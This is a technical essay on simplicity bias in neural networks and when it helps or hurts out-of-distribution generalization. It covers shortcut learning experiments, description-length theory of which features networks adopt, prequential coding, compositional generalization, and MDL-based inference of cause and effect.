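# When Simplicity Bias Helps Out-of-Distribution Generalization

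## Simplicity bias and the case against it

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learner to fit its data with simple functions even when more complex ones would also fit. Researchers study it mostly in neural networks, the adjustable functions behind most current machine learning. A large network has enough parameters (adjustable numbers) to memorize every training example, yet training usually produces a much simpler rule. This tendency may explain why networks do well on new data that resemble the training data. Researchers also blame it for failures of out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization, which means performance on data from a different distribution than the training data.

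A network might learn to recognize cows from photographs in which most of them stand on grass. The animal's shape and the green background then both predict the label, and a rule based on either will score well on further photographs from the same collection. Testing the network on photographs of cows on a beach introduces a distribution shift, a change between the data a model learned from and the data it is later given. Shape is a core feature here, meaning a property of the input whose relation to the label still holds after the shift. Grass is a spurious feature, since it predicts the label in training but not reliably afterwards. Shortcut learning is reliance on a spurious feature when a core feature was available. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes networks that fail to recognize cows outside grassy settings, and also the reverse error,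 in which a network labels a lush hillside without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

An ordinary test does not expose a shortcut, because the test images come from the same source as the training images. To show this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images of the same kind but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. Three rules fitted the original images equally well (the shape, the location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), so the network could not tell from the training data which rule was intended.

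Standard training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss on the training data without correcting for spurious features. Any rule that predicts the training labels satisfies this objective, so which rule a network learns depends on the assumptions built into the learner, including simplicity bias.

### Where the bias comes from

One explanation starts with the architecture, the layout of the network before any training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked at which functions a network computes when its parameters are set at random. Their test network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. Seven binary inputs can form 128 patterns, so there are 2^128 possible functions, and the network can express almost all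 of them. If the architecture favoured none of them, a sample of ten billion random settings would practically never produce the same function twice. But some functions came up repeatedly, and the frequent ones were all simple, which means that simple functions occupy far more of the parameter space. A curve fitted to the ranked frequencies puts the gap in probability between the most and least likely functions at about 39 orders of magnitude, though this is an extrapolation because no feasible sample reaches the rare end. The same network generalized badly when the function it had to learn was complex, so the benefit depends on the target being simple too.

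A rival explanation is that networks learn simple functions first because of how they are trained. The usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared networks during training with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted input values and applies a threshold. Their measure is I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L), where I(F;Y) is the information that the network's prediction F carries about the label Y, and I(F;Y|L) is the information F still adds once the linear prediction L is known. The difference is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier can account for.

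When a neural network trained on one image task first matched a linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the label. A random classifier exactly as informative as the linear one accounted for 31%. Later in training, the network learned more complex patterns but kept the information it shared with the linear classifier, even after it fitted every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open the right notion of complexity and suggest that it may depend on the algorithm, the initial parameters and the architecture.

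The two accounts are probably compatible. Valle Pérez and colleagues doubt that SGD is the fundamental cause, because networks trained by other methods generalize almost as well. But one can construct by hand a network that fits its data and generalizes terribly, so the architecture alone cannot rule out such solutions. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) points to a link between the two accounts: the probability that SGD finds a given function correlates well with the probability that random parameters yield that function, given that they fit the training data. Both accounts predict which of several fitting rules a network will adopt, but not whether that rule will still work after a distribution shift.

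### Simplicity in bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. Changing the computer changes these lengths by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines the complexity of a feature as that of the simplest function that reproduces the feature's labelling of the training data to within a small error. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so experiments need approximations. Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which grows with the number of distinct patterns a simple compression routine finds in a string.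 They apply the bound P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, and the constants a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the bound by the same factor. The general theory shows what form the bias takes if an architecture has one, but it does not prove that a given architecture is biased; the evidence for that came from the sampling.

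Two-part description length is the number of bits needed to state a model and then the data with the model's help. Unlike the complexity of the model alone, it includes the bits needed to correct the model's mistakes. Suppose someone must send the labels of a thousand photographs, each "cow" or "no cow", to a receiver who already has the pictures. Sending the labels one by one takes 1,000 bits. A crude rule might take 50 bits to state and get ten photographs wrong. Stating the number of exceptions takes about 10 more bits and identifying them takes about 78, for a total of about 138. The crude rule therefore gives a shorter description than a perfect rule that takes 200 bits to state, but a longer one than a perfect rule that takes 100.

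### Networks that used only the simplest feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) presents the strongest experimental case against the bias. Earlier writers had praised the bias without defining "simple" precisely, and had mostly used data in which every useful feature was simple. Shah and colleagues built datasets whose features they knew and could rank by simplicity. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone, which is one of several competing measures in the literature.

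In the main synthetic dataset, each example is a list of 50 numbers. The first is a linear feature. It lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single threshold separates the classes. The other 49 are slab features, in which the two classes occupy five alternating intervals, so separating them takes four thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers predicts the label perfectly. Another dataset has one five-slab feature and many seven-slab features, so even its simplest feature is nonlinear. The researchers also rotated the data at random so that no single network input corresponded to a single feature.

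A dataset closer to real images combined pictures from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Every image in one class showed a zero with a car, and every image in the other showed a one with a truck. The training set held 50,000 of these combined images. The digits correspond to the linear feature and the vehicles to the slabs.

To find out which parts of the input a trained network used, Shah and colleagues randomized one part at a time. They replaced that part of each test example with the same part of another randomly chosen example, so that it no longer predicted the label. They then computed the AUC, which is 1.00 when the model ranks every positive example above every negative one and about 0.5 when its ranking is unrelated to the label.

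| Data | Simplest feature | AUC with the simplest feature randomized | AUC with all other features randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear and many five-slab features | Linear | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One five-slab and many seven-slab features | Five-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR images, three pairings of classes | Digit | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |

The synthetic rows cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and the image row covers four well-known image classifiers. The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, and scrambling all the others did not change the confidence of their predictions. On the synthetic data, this held even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. Changing the optimizer or activation function made no difference, nor did adding dropout or weight penalties, which are commonly used to reduce overfitting.

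The complex features in the synthetic data were not too hard to learn. Once the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs. The evidence from the image data is less clear, because one of the four classifiers, trained on the vehicles alone, reached only 95.4%. Relying on the digits could therefore help a network reach a lower loss on those data.

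Simplicity bias can lower accuracy even without a distribution shift. In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, while the seven-slab features could predict all of them. The networks still used only the linear feature and reached only about 95% accuracy on test data from the training distribution, even after a search over learning rates and other settings.

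Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The data in their theorem have one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and d − 2 coordinates of pure noise. After training, the weights on the linear coordinate exceed those on the slab coordinate by a factor of roughly the square root of d, and the slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values. Three years later, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to datasets whose features are independent of one another given the label. If one coordinate separates the classes linearly and others separate them only nonlinearly, a sufficiently wide network relies on the linear coordinate alone, no matter how many of the others there are. The proof assumes infinite width and convergence of training, among other technical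 conditions, and it does not extend to deeper networks. Morwani and colleagues remark that the earlier demonstrations all used specially constructed data. They also found that networks trained on two photographic datasets depend on only a small part of the input's dimensions, even though the remaining dimensions also predict the label well.

So a strong simplicity bias is hard to dispute, at least where a very simple feature suffices. Whether this bias leads to OOD failure also depends on which features tend to be spurious.

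### The argument from task difficulty

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) gives a general reason to expect this bias to hurt out-of-distribution generalization. Every dataset contains accidental patterns from how people collected it, such as cows photographed mostly in pastures. Harder tasks require a model to learn a more complex mechanism, so an accidental pattern is more likely to be simpler than that mechanism. A model that prefers simple patterns will then learn the accidental one instead. In image recognition, that pattern may be the background. In language tasks, it may be the presence of certain words, when the right answer depends on the meaning of the whole sentence.

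Counting programs gives the argument some support. Fewer than 2^n programs are shorter than n bits, so each additional bit in the true mechanism doubles the number of possible simpler rivals. But a rival does harm only if it predicts the labels in the available data but not in later data. The count doesn't show how many rivals meet both conditions, which depends on the world and on the people who gather the data.

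Teney and colleagues illustrated the danger with collages of four pictures, each predictive of the label: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. They trained 32 networks from different random starts and measured the best network's accuracy on each picture with the other three scrambled. Accuracy was 99.7% on the digit and about chance on the others, at 50.0%, 51.2% and 50.1%. Training the networks to differ from one another recovered part of what they had missed. The same networks could learn the other pictures when only one of them was predictive, though less well than the digit, at 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7%. As with the vehicles, the simplest feature was also the one these networks could use most accurately, so the collages cannot separate the effect of simplicity from the effect of accuracy, whereas Shah and colleagues' noisy linear feature can.

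Teney and colleagues make a more limited argument than some researchers in language processing, who had treated any simple correlation in a dataset as probably spurious. They reply that such rules of thumb hold for particular tasks or datasets and cannot be universal, although they may become more useful as tasks get harder. They also stress that the training data do not determine which feature is the right one. The same photographs of people climbing rocks, with the same annotations, could teach a model about either activities or places.

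### Who decides which feature breaks

Likewise, nothing in the MNIST-CIFAR images makes the digit spurious and the vehicle core. Both predict the label in training, and they differ only once an experimenter chooses which to scramble. The network drops to chance if the experimenter scrambles the digits. If the experimenter scrambles the vehicles instead, the same network, with the same simplicity bias, scores 1.00. It generalizes perfectly to this OOD data because it ignored the vehicles. A network that relied on both features would have been at some risk under either shift.

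The experiment counts against simplicity bias because its designers made the simple feature the unreliable one. Shah and colleagues state as a hypothesis that spurious features are simple. They use this hypothesis to connect their results with failures in practice, but they do not test it in any of their experiments.

Familiar cases lend some support to the idea that spurious features are the simpler ones. Grass is presumably easier to detect than a cow. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did poorly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which is surely simpler than the signs of disease. But people notice such shortcuts because they are easy to see and describe, so the famous failures are a poor sample. Geirhos and colleagues also mention spurious features that are fine high-frequency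 patterns, almost invisible to the human eye. Mucsányi and colleagues warn practitioners that the spurious feature is sometimes the more complex one, in which case remedies that assume the opposite will fail. If this happens often, simplicity bias protects a network about as readily as it harms it. Shah and colleagues chose to tie the simple feature to the relation that breaks, so their data could not show how often this happens in practice.

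## When compression theory predicts a robust solution

Shah and colleagues' networks relied on only the simplest feature when every feature predicted the label perfectly. In most real data, features also differ in how well they predict, so a learner that favours simple rules has to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Two-part description length measures this trade-off in bits, and the balance depends on the size of the dataset. In the earlier example of a thousand photographs, a 50-bit rule with ten mistakes gave a shorter description than a perfect 200-bit rule. With a million photographs and the same error rate, correcting the simpler rule's mistakes would take about 80,000 bits, so the perfect rule would give the shorter description.

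In 2026, researchers developed this observation into a theory of which features neural networks use. They treat a trained network as if it were the shortest two-part description of its training data. Under this theory, simplicity bias leads to a robust solution within a certain range of dataset sizes, and to different kinds of failure below and above it.

### Three competing models

Let L be the number of bits it takes to state a model. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, a sender can encode that label in −log2 p bits. A confident correct prediction therefore costs almost nothing, and a confident mistake costs a lot. The average cost per label has a floor, because some labels remain uncertain even to someone who knows everything about the input. This floor is the same for all models, so it does not affect the comparison between them. Let D be the average number of bits per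 example by which a model exceeds the floor. For N training examples, the shortest description comes from the model with the smallest value of

L + N × D

The sender states the model only once, but the excess cost D arises again with every example.

The theory compares three models. In the cow example, the spurious model uses only the grass, and the robust model uses only the animal's shape. The Bayes-optimal model uses every cue that helps it make the best possible predictions on the training distribution. It might identify individual farms by their fences and use how often each farm's pictures show a cow. These details don't help on new farms, so the model is optimal only for the training distribution. In the typical case, the spurious model has the shortest description and predicts worst in training, while the Bayes-optimal model has the longest description and a D of zero.

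The robust model gives a shorter description than the spurious one when L_robust + N × D_robust is less than L_spurious + N × D_spurious. Solving for N gives the smallest dataset for which it wins:

N_min = (L_robust − L_spurious) / (D_spurious − D_robust)

The numerator is the extra cost of stating the robust model, and the denominator is what this model saves on each example. The same comparison between the robust and Bayes-optimal models gives the largest dataset for which the robust one wins:

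N_max = (L_bayes − L_robust) / (D_robust − D_bayes)

Suppose the spurious, robust and Bayes-optimal models take 100, 400 and 2,400 bits to state, and use 0.35, 0.20 and 0 excess bits per example. Then N_min is 300/0.15, or 2,000 examples, and N_max is 2,000/0.20, or 10,000 examples. The total number of bits for each model at three dataset sizes is as follows.

| Training examples | Spurious | Robust | Bayes-optimal |
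|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 450 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 5,000 | 1,850 | 1,400 | 2,400 |
| 20,000 | 7,100 | 4,400 | 2,400 |

This window of dataset sizes exists only if the robust model is simple enough. With these numbers, L_robust must be below about 1,086 bits. If the robust model took 1,400 bits to state, it would overtake the spurious model only at about 8,667 examples, but it would already lose to the Bayes-optimal model from 5,000. The learner would therefore switch directly from the spurious to the Bayes-optimal model at about 6,571 examples (2,300/0.35) and never adopt the robust one. If the robust model took only 50 bits, it would be both simpler and more accurate than the spurious model, so the learner would prefer it from the start until 11,750 examples.

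More data from the same source can therefore help or harm. Below N_min, adding examples helps because the shortcut's mistakes eventually add more to the description length than its simplicity saves. Above N_max, more examples do harm because learning complex details that will not hold elsewhere now shortens the total description. The researchers conclude that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes act as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting too much detail. There is no upper limit if the robust model predicts the training labels as well as any model can, since D_robust then equals D_bayes. With very few examples, even the spurious model may take more bits to describe than it saves, and the shortest description is then a list of the labels, which corresponds to memorization. Pretraining on other data could lower L_robust, so that fewer examples are needed to favor the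 robust model.

These formulas would fit almost any outcome if one could choose the description lengths after seeing the result. For instance, Shah and colleagues' networks kept using the noisy linear feature although the slab features predicted the labels better. This is consistent with the theory only if a slab model would have needed more extra bits to describe than it saved in encoding the labels of the whole training set. A test of the theory therefore needs an estimate of L that does not depend on which feature the network ends up using.

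### Prequential coding

Writing out a neural network's parameters, the obvious way to describe it, produces a very long description. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several ways of sending the labels of the 60,000 MNIST training digits to someone who already has the images. Sending the labels without a model takes 199,000 bits, while an accurate network's parameters alone take more than 8.6 million bits at ordinary precision.

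Prequential coding sends the labels without sending the network's parameters. The sender and receiver first agree on an architecture, a training procedure and the random numbers used in training. The sender transmits a small block of labels without a model. Both parties then train the same network on that block and use its predictions to encode and decode the next one, which takes −log2(p) bits per label, where p is the probability the network gave that label. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this for each block until the receiver has all the labels. The receiver can then train the final network too.

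Blier and Ollivier encoded the MNIST labels in 4,100 bits with a prequential code, compared with 22,200 for a variational code, which describes the parameters to a limited precision. For CIFAR-10, the prequential code took 45,300 bits, compared with 166,000 without a model. A network with very many parameters can therefore still give a short description of its data, because it predicts new labels well after seeing only some of them.

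The prequential total covers both the data and the model. To estimate L, one subtracts the number of bits needed to send the same labels if the receiver had the final network from the start. Suppose encoding each label with the network's predictions takes 1 bit more than with the final network's for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits more for the next 200, 0.1 bits more for the next 1,000, and nothing extra after that. The estimate of L is then 300 bits. This is the area between the learning curve and its final level on a graph of the loss against the number of examples. By this measure, a model is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

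The subtraction needs some justification, since the code itself contains only labels. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats it as a heuristic and a useful starting point for crude estimates. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial proof for a version that subtracts the final network's loss on its training data. On average, the difference is at least the description length of the trained parameters, given a code suited to the parameters that the training procedure tends to produce. The proof requires the trained network to give the training labels at least as much probability as would an observer who knew the inputs, the parameters and the training procedure. This condition fails when the network fits its data poorly or has memorized them so thoroughly that the parameters reveal the labels.

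Yang and colleagues could not check this condition directly, so they tested whether the estimate tracks the gap between training and test performance. Among 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, three of 99 networks had negative estimates, which make no sense as description lengths, and all three had fitted their training data badly. These tests used ordinary test data, so they support prequential coding as a measure of complexity but not the predictions about distribution shift. An upper bound can also be too high by different amounts for different features, which would move the predicted window.

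Two further properties of the estimate L affect how to interpret N_min and N_max: it includes the learner's early mistakes, and it may differ for the same rule with a different architecture or training method. Large networks often predict badly after only a few examples. One of Blier and Ollivier's image classifiers needed 5,000 CIFAR-10 examples before its total code length for the labels fell below that of encoding them without a model, although its code length per new label had dropped below the no-model level after 1,000.

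The formulas also treat L as fixed. In classical theory, the description length of a model with d parameters grows as (d/2) log2 n with the number of examples n, because more data justify stating each parameter more precisely. With 100 parameters, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples adds about 166 bits. Neural networks rarely meet the assumptions behind this result, but it suggests that the edges of the window are only approximate.

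### A test with coloured digits

A test of the compression theory uses a task built from 280,000 images of handwritten digits. A network has to decide whether each digit is at least five. The digit's shape is the robust feature, and flipping some of the labels makes it less predictive. Each image also belongs to one of two environments, which stand for different sources of data. In one environment, images with the label 0 are green and those with the label 1 are red, while the other environment reverses the colours. Colour alone predicts 75% of the labels if three quarters of the images come from one environment, but does no better than chance if both environments are equally common.

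Some images also carry a watermark, a column of 32 binary pixels along the right edge. The researchers gave each environment its own bank of random patterns and drew its watermarks from that bank. A network that has memorized all the patterns can tell which environment an image comes from and then infer the label from its colour. Larger banks make this strategy more complex without making it less accurate.

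To estimate L for each feature, the researchers trained networks on versions of the data with everything except that feature shuffled, and measured the prequential code length. They estimated the number of bits needed per label from the networks' loss on new images from the original distribution. They also included partly trained networks as candidates, since a network that has learned only the rough outlines of digits takes fewer bits to describe but predicts less well. The predicted switching point is the dataset size at which the shortest description changes from one feature to another.

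They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes to see which feature each one used. Like Shah and colleagues, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. The observed switching point is the dataset size at which the drop for one feature overtakes the drop for the other.

In one experiment, three quarters of the images came from the same environment, the digits predicted the labels perfectly, and there were no watermarks. Encoding the labels using colour then takes about 0.81 more bits per label than using a perfectly learned digit rule. The networks relied on colour when they had few examples and switched to the digit when they had more. In another experiment, the environments were equally common, 15% of the labels were flipped relative to the digit, and each environment had 50 watermark patterns. The networks relied on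 the digit most at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which together with colour predicted even the flipped labels. This switch marks the upper edge of the window, where more data made the networks less robust.

Across all the variations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976, and the points lay close to the line where the two are equal. As the formulas predict, making colour less predictive caused an earlier switch to the digit, making the digit less predictive caused an earlier switch to the watermarks, and increasing the number of watermark patterns delayed the switch to the watermarks.

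The theory's main limitation is that each candidate model uses its own separate set of features. The theory therefore predicts sudden switches, whereas the networks shifted gradually and used both features for a while. Features in natural data often overlap, and each may predict only part of the labels, so the best description could combine several of them and there might be no clear switch. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because prequential coding requires training from scratch at many dataset sizes.

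The high correlation is also less surprising than it appears, because the researchers estimated L from how quickly a network learns each feature on its own, then used L to predict when a network of the same kind would adopt that feature in competition with others. The result is good evidence that networks trade ease of learning against predictive power, but weaker evidence that they favor short descriptions when length is defined independently of the learner.

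One also cannot locate the window from the training data alone. The formulas can predict that a network will move from colour to digits to watermarks, but someone still has to know that the digit is the feature that will stay predictive when the distribution shifts. Simplicity bias helped in the watermark experiment because the designers had made the unreliable strategy more complex.

### Combinations absent from training

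Compression theory relies on differences in how well models predict the training labels. If two models fit the training distribution equally well, the denominator of N_min is zero, and no amount of data from that distribution will separate them. The theory then predicts that the simpler model will be preferred at every dataset size. This was the case in Shah and colleagues' main experiments, where the simpler feature failed. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies another such case, in which the simplest solution may well be the right one.

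Researchers trained a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, to draw circles from a description. The circles varied in colour, size and background shade, with two options for each, giving eight combinations. The training set held 50,000 images of each of four combinations: one starting combination and the three that differ from it in a single attribute. The model then drew the other four combinations accurately, although it had never seen two of these changes together. A model could have fit all the training images and still drawn something else for the missing combinations.

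To find out what distinguishes the solution that generalizes, Ge and colleagues replaced the images with points in space. Each combination became a corner of a cube, such as (0,1,0). They trained a small network with 128 hidden units to output the same three numbers it received, using 400 points, 100 around each of the four training corners. Its mean squared error was between 0.004 and 0.016 near the unseen corners, compared with 0.0006 in training. The typical error near the unseen corners was therefore about 0.06 to 0.12 per coordinate on a cube with sides of length 1, so the network had learned roughly the right rule everywhere.

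They then deliberately trained networks to fit the same four corners but give wrong answers at the other four, by adding 400 training points with altered outputs around the previously unseen corners. Eighty trials moved the outputs for each of these corners to a random location, another 20 moved them to a randomly chosen corner of the cube, and a last group moved them gradually from the correct output x to the flipped output (1,1,1) − x. Ge and colleagues measured complexity by the sum of all squared weights and biases, and the networks with wrong answers consistently had larger sums than the network trained on the four corners alone.

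This comparison does not show that the correct rule is simpler, because the networks with wrong answers had to fit 800 points instead of 400. Adding points to a set can never reduce the smallest weight norm with which a network can fit it, because any network that fits the larger set also fits the smaller one. Fitting the additional points could therefore have raised the norm even if they had followed the correct rule.

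One trial, at the start of the gradual series, does provide a fair baseline. Its network was trained on 800 points around all eight corners, all with correct outputs, and should be compared with the networks that fitted 800 points with altered outputs. Ge and colleagues include this comparison in a graph but base their stated conclusion on the network trained on 400 points.

Ren and Sutherland's *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics* argues more directly that the correct rule is simple in cases like this. It shows that, among all one-to-one mappings, those that treat each attribute separately have the shortest codes. If a one-to-one mapping of the cube's corners leaves the four training corners in place, it can assign the other four in 24 ways. Only one of these treats each coordinate separately, and it is the correct one. A learner that favours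 separate rules for background, colour and size will therefore fill in the missing combinations correctly, provided that the attributes are independent. If one unseen combination were an exception, the same preference would lead to the wrong answer.

### Guarantees when the true model is simplest

Ge and colleagues also prove how quickly a learner can find the true model if simplicity does point to it. They assume that only the distribution of inputs changes after the shift, while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Many settings of the parameters β may fit the training distribution equally well. R(β) is a measure of complexity chosen in advance, such as the sum of the squared parameters, and the central assumption is that the true parameters β* have the smallest R among all these settings. Given n examples, the learner picks the β that minimizes

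average training loss + λ × R(β)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on complexity.

In the constant-gap case, every rival that fits the training distribution has an R that exceeds R(β*) by at least a fixed Δ. With a finite sample, a rival may by chance appear to fit better than the true model, but under the theorem's assumptions by at most 2B√(log n / n), where B is a constant. Setting λ to (8B/Δ)√(log n / n) gives the true model an advantage of at least 8B√(log n / n) from the penalty, which outweighs the rival's apparent advantage in fit. The penalty shrinks as n grows, so it distorts the final estimate less and less.

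The resulting bound on the excess loss after the shift falls as 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, so ten times as much data reduces it roughly tenfold. One part of the bound depends on how well the training data determine the parameters that matter after the shift. Another is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap in simplicity, Δ, quadruples it. The bound holds only above a minimum sample size, which also depends on the gap.

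The vanishing-gap theorem is for cases where rivals can be almost as simple as the true model. It requires any rival whose complexity exceeds R(β*) by a small amount Δ to lie within a distance Δ^τ of β*, with τ at least 9. The bound then falls as 1/n^(1 − 2/(3τ)), again apart from logarithmic factors. For τ = 9 the exponent is about 0.93, so reducing the bound tenfold takes about twelve times as much data.

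This condition is extremely demanding. With τ = 9, a rival whose complexity exceeds that of the true model by 0.1 must lie within a billionth of a unit of β*. The theorem also assumes that R is smooth, so moving a small distance r from β* changes R by at most a constant times r. But the condition requires a change of at least r^(1/9), which is far larger when r is tiny. If the solutions form a continuous surface around β*, which is the intended setting, points close enough to β* will violate the condition. The assumptions as stated therefore appear to exclude the cases the theorem was written for, and the constant-gap result is safer to rely on.

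Both theorems are difficult to apply to neural networks. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes neither what a network computes nor its weight norm, but it generally gives a different β. Some parameter settings at a distance from the true one are therefore just as simple, which the assumptions forbid. Ge and colleagues describe a similar problem in a simpler model and propose treating equivalent parameter settings as one, but they leave the proof to future work. The theorems also concern a learner with an explicit penalty on complexity, whereas the published settings for the small networks list no such penalty, so the theorems do not show that standard training would find the same solution.

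The choice of R matters too. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) also starts from Occam's razor, but defines a simple hypothesis as one that depends on few features. A rule that uses one feature in a complicated way would be simple by this standard, though it might need large weights.

The constant-gap theorem shows that a penalty on complexity finds the simplest model that fits the training distribution. The claim that this model also works after the shift is an assumption. It presumably fails for the MNIST-CIFAR images if the shift scrambles the digits, and more data from the training distribution would not reveal the failure.

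## Whether causal models are the shortest descriptions

Ge and colleagues had to assume that the simplest model that fits the training distribution still works after the shift. Research on causality offers a possible reason to expect this. A causal model describes the processes that produced the data, and a change in the world often alters only one of these processes. If the causal model were also the shortest description of the data, a simplicity bias would make a learner more likely to find it.

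*Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (Marx and Vreeken, 2021) uses the example of altitude and temperature in cities in the same climate zone. Lifting a city would make it colder, but heating its houses would not change its altitude, so altitude is the cause. The physics of the atmosphere determines how altitude affects temperature, whereas geography and history determined where people built the cities. The distribution of altitudes, P(altitude), therefore carries no information about the rule that links temperature to altitude, P(temperature | altitude). This is an example of the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the processes generating a system's variables carry no information about one another.

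The rule for guessing altitude from temperature, P(altitude | temperature), is not independent in this way. In a country without mountains, a low temperature is not evidence of high altitude. Moving from a mountainous country to a flat one changes both this rule and the distribution of temperatures, but the physical effect of altitude on temperature stays the same.

### From independent mechanisms to bits

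In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) express this independence through Kolmogorov complexity. They begin with single objects, written as strings of bits. The information that two strings x and y share is K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), the number of bits saved by describing them together. If the strings share a lot, one probably influenced the other, or both have a common cause. For instance, if two people write down the same 1,000 binary digits, they have probably communicated. But if the digits are the beginning of π, a short program can print them, so describing the two strings together saves few bits and the match could be a coincidence.

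The algorithmic Markov condition extends this idea to a network of causes. Once an object's direct causes are known, the other objects that it does not influence provide no further information about it. An equivalent statement is that the shortest description of all the objects describes each one given its direct causes:

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = K(x₁ | its causes) + … + K(xₙ | its causes)

Here and below, equalities and inequalities between complexities hold up to a constant that depends on the reference computer, and the causes are given in their most compressed form. Janzing and Schölkopf prove the condition for any system in which a short program computes each object from its direct causes and an input that is independent of the other objects' inputs.

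For a single pair, this condition cannot tell cause from effect. It is a general theorem that describing x and then y given x takes as many bits as describing y and then x given y. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore add a postulate about probability distributions, which Lemeire and Dirkx had already formulated. The shortest description of a joint distribution, it states, consists of separate descriptions of the causal mechanisms. If X causes Y, then

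K(P(X,Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X))

To motivate this, they imagine a source that emits values of X and a machine that turns each value into a value of Y. If nobody designed the machine with the source in mind, knowing one should not help to describe the other. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025) use this postulate, the independence of mechanisms, in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* to trace an anomalous observation back to the mechanism that malfunctioned.

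The inequality between the two directions takes one more step. Anyone who has P(Y) and P(X|Y) can multiply them to get the joint distribution, and a short program does the multiplication. So K(P(X,Y)) is at most K(P(Y)) + K(P(X|Y)), whatever causes what. Combining this with the postulate gives

K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect | cause)) ≤ K(P(effect)) + K(P(cause | effect))

The upper limit on K(P(X,Y)) is a theorem, but the claim that the causal direction reaches this limit is the postulate, and no mathematical argument can establish it for the real world. The inequality also allows the causal and backward descriptions to be equally long. The causal description is strictly shorter only if the two backward parts, P(effect) and P(cause | effect), share information that the backward description has to repeat.

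### Bits that the backward description repeats

Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and a rain sensor gives the wrong reading on 10% of days, regardless of the weather. The noise is additive if we write rain as 1, dry weather as 0 and an error as 1, and count 1 + 1 as 0. Two numbers, 0.20 and 0.10, describe the joint distribution in the causal direction, from weather to reading.

The backward description needs three numbers. The sensor reports rain on 26% of days, and the probability of rain is 0.692 when it does and 0.027 when it does not. With those two probabilities fixed, the sensor's two error rates are equal only if it reports rain on 26% of days. If it reported rain on 50% of days, it would miss 3.8% of rainy days and raise a false alarm on 24.0% of dry ones. Someone who believed that the sensor caused the weather would have to treat the equal error rates as a coincidence.

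In an example this small, the unspecified constant could easily outweigh the extra number. Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, prove a result that also covers larger cases. Suppose X takes the 101 values from 0 to 100, and Y is X plus independent noise, with sums above 100 starting again from zero. If X and the noise each have a distribution with 100 free probabilities of 10 bits, the causal description takes about 2,000 bits. According to the theorem, P(Y) and P(X|Y) share at least K(P(Y)) − 2 log₂ 101 bits, which is about 987 if P(Y) also takes 1,000 bits. P(X|Y) alone almost determines the whole joint distribution, so it takes about 2,000 bits, and the backward description takes about 3,000.

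The theorem requires a prime number of values and that every combination of X and Y be possible. It also shows that the causal direction is harder to detect when the effect has a simple distribution, because the backward description then repeats less information. Janzing and Schölkopf show that, in general, the backward description takes at most twice as many bits as the causal one, because each of its two parts can be computed from the joint distribution.

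### Choosing a direction from data

In practice, nobody knows the true distributions or can compute their Kolmogorov complexity. Researchers therefore use the minimum description length principle, which restricts the search to a chosen class of models. For the direction X → Y, the description has four parts:

L(model of X) + L(data on X, given this model) + L(model of Y given X) + L(data on Y, given X and this model)

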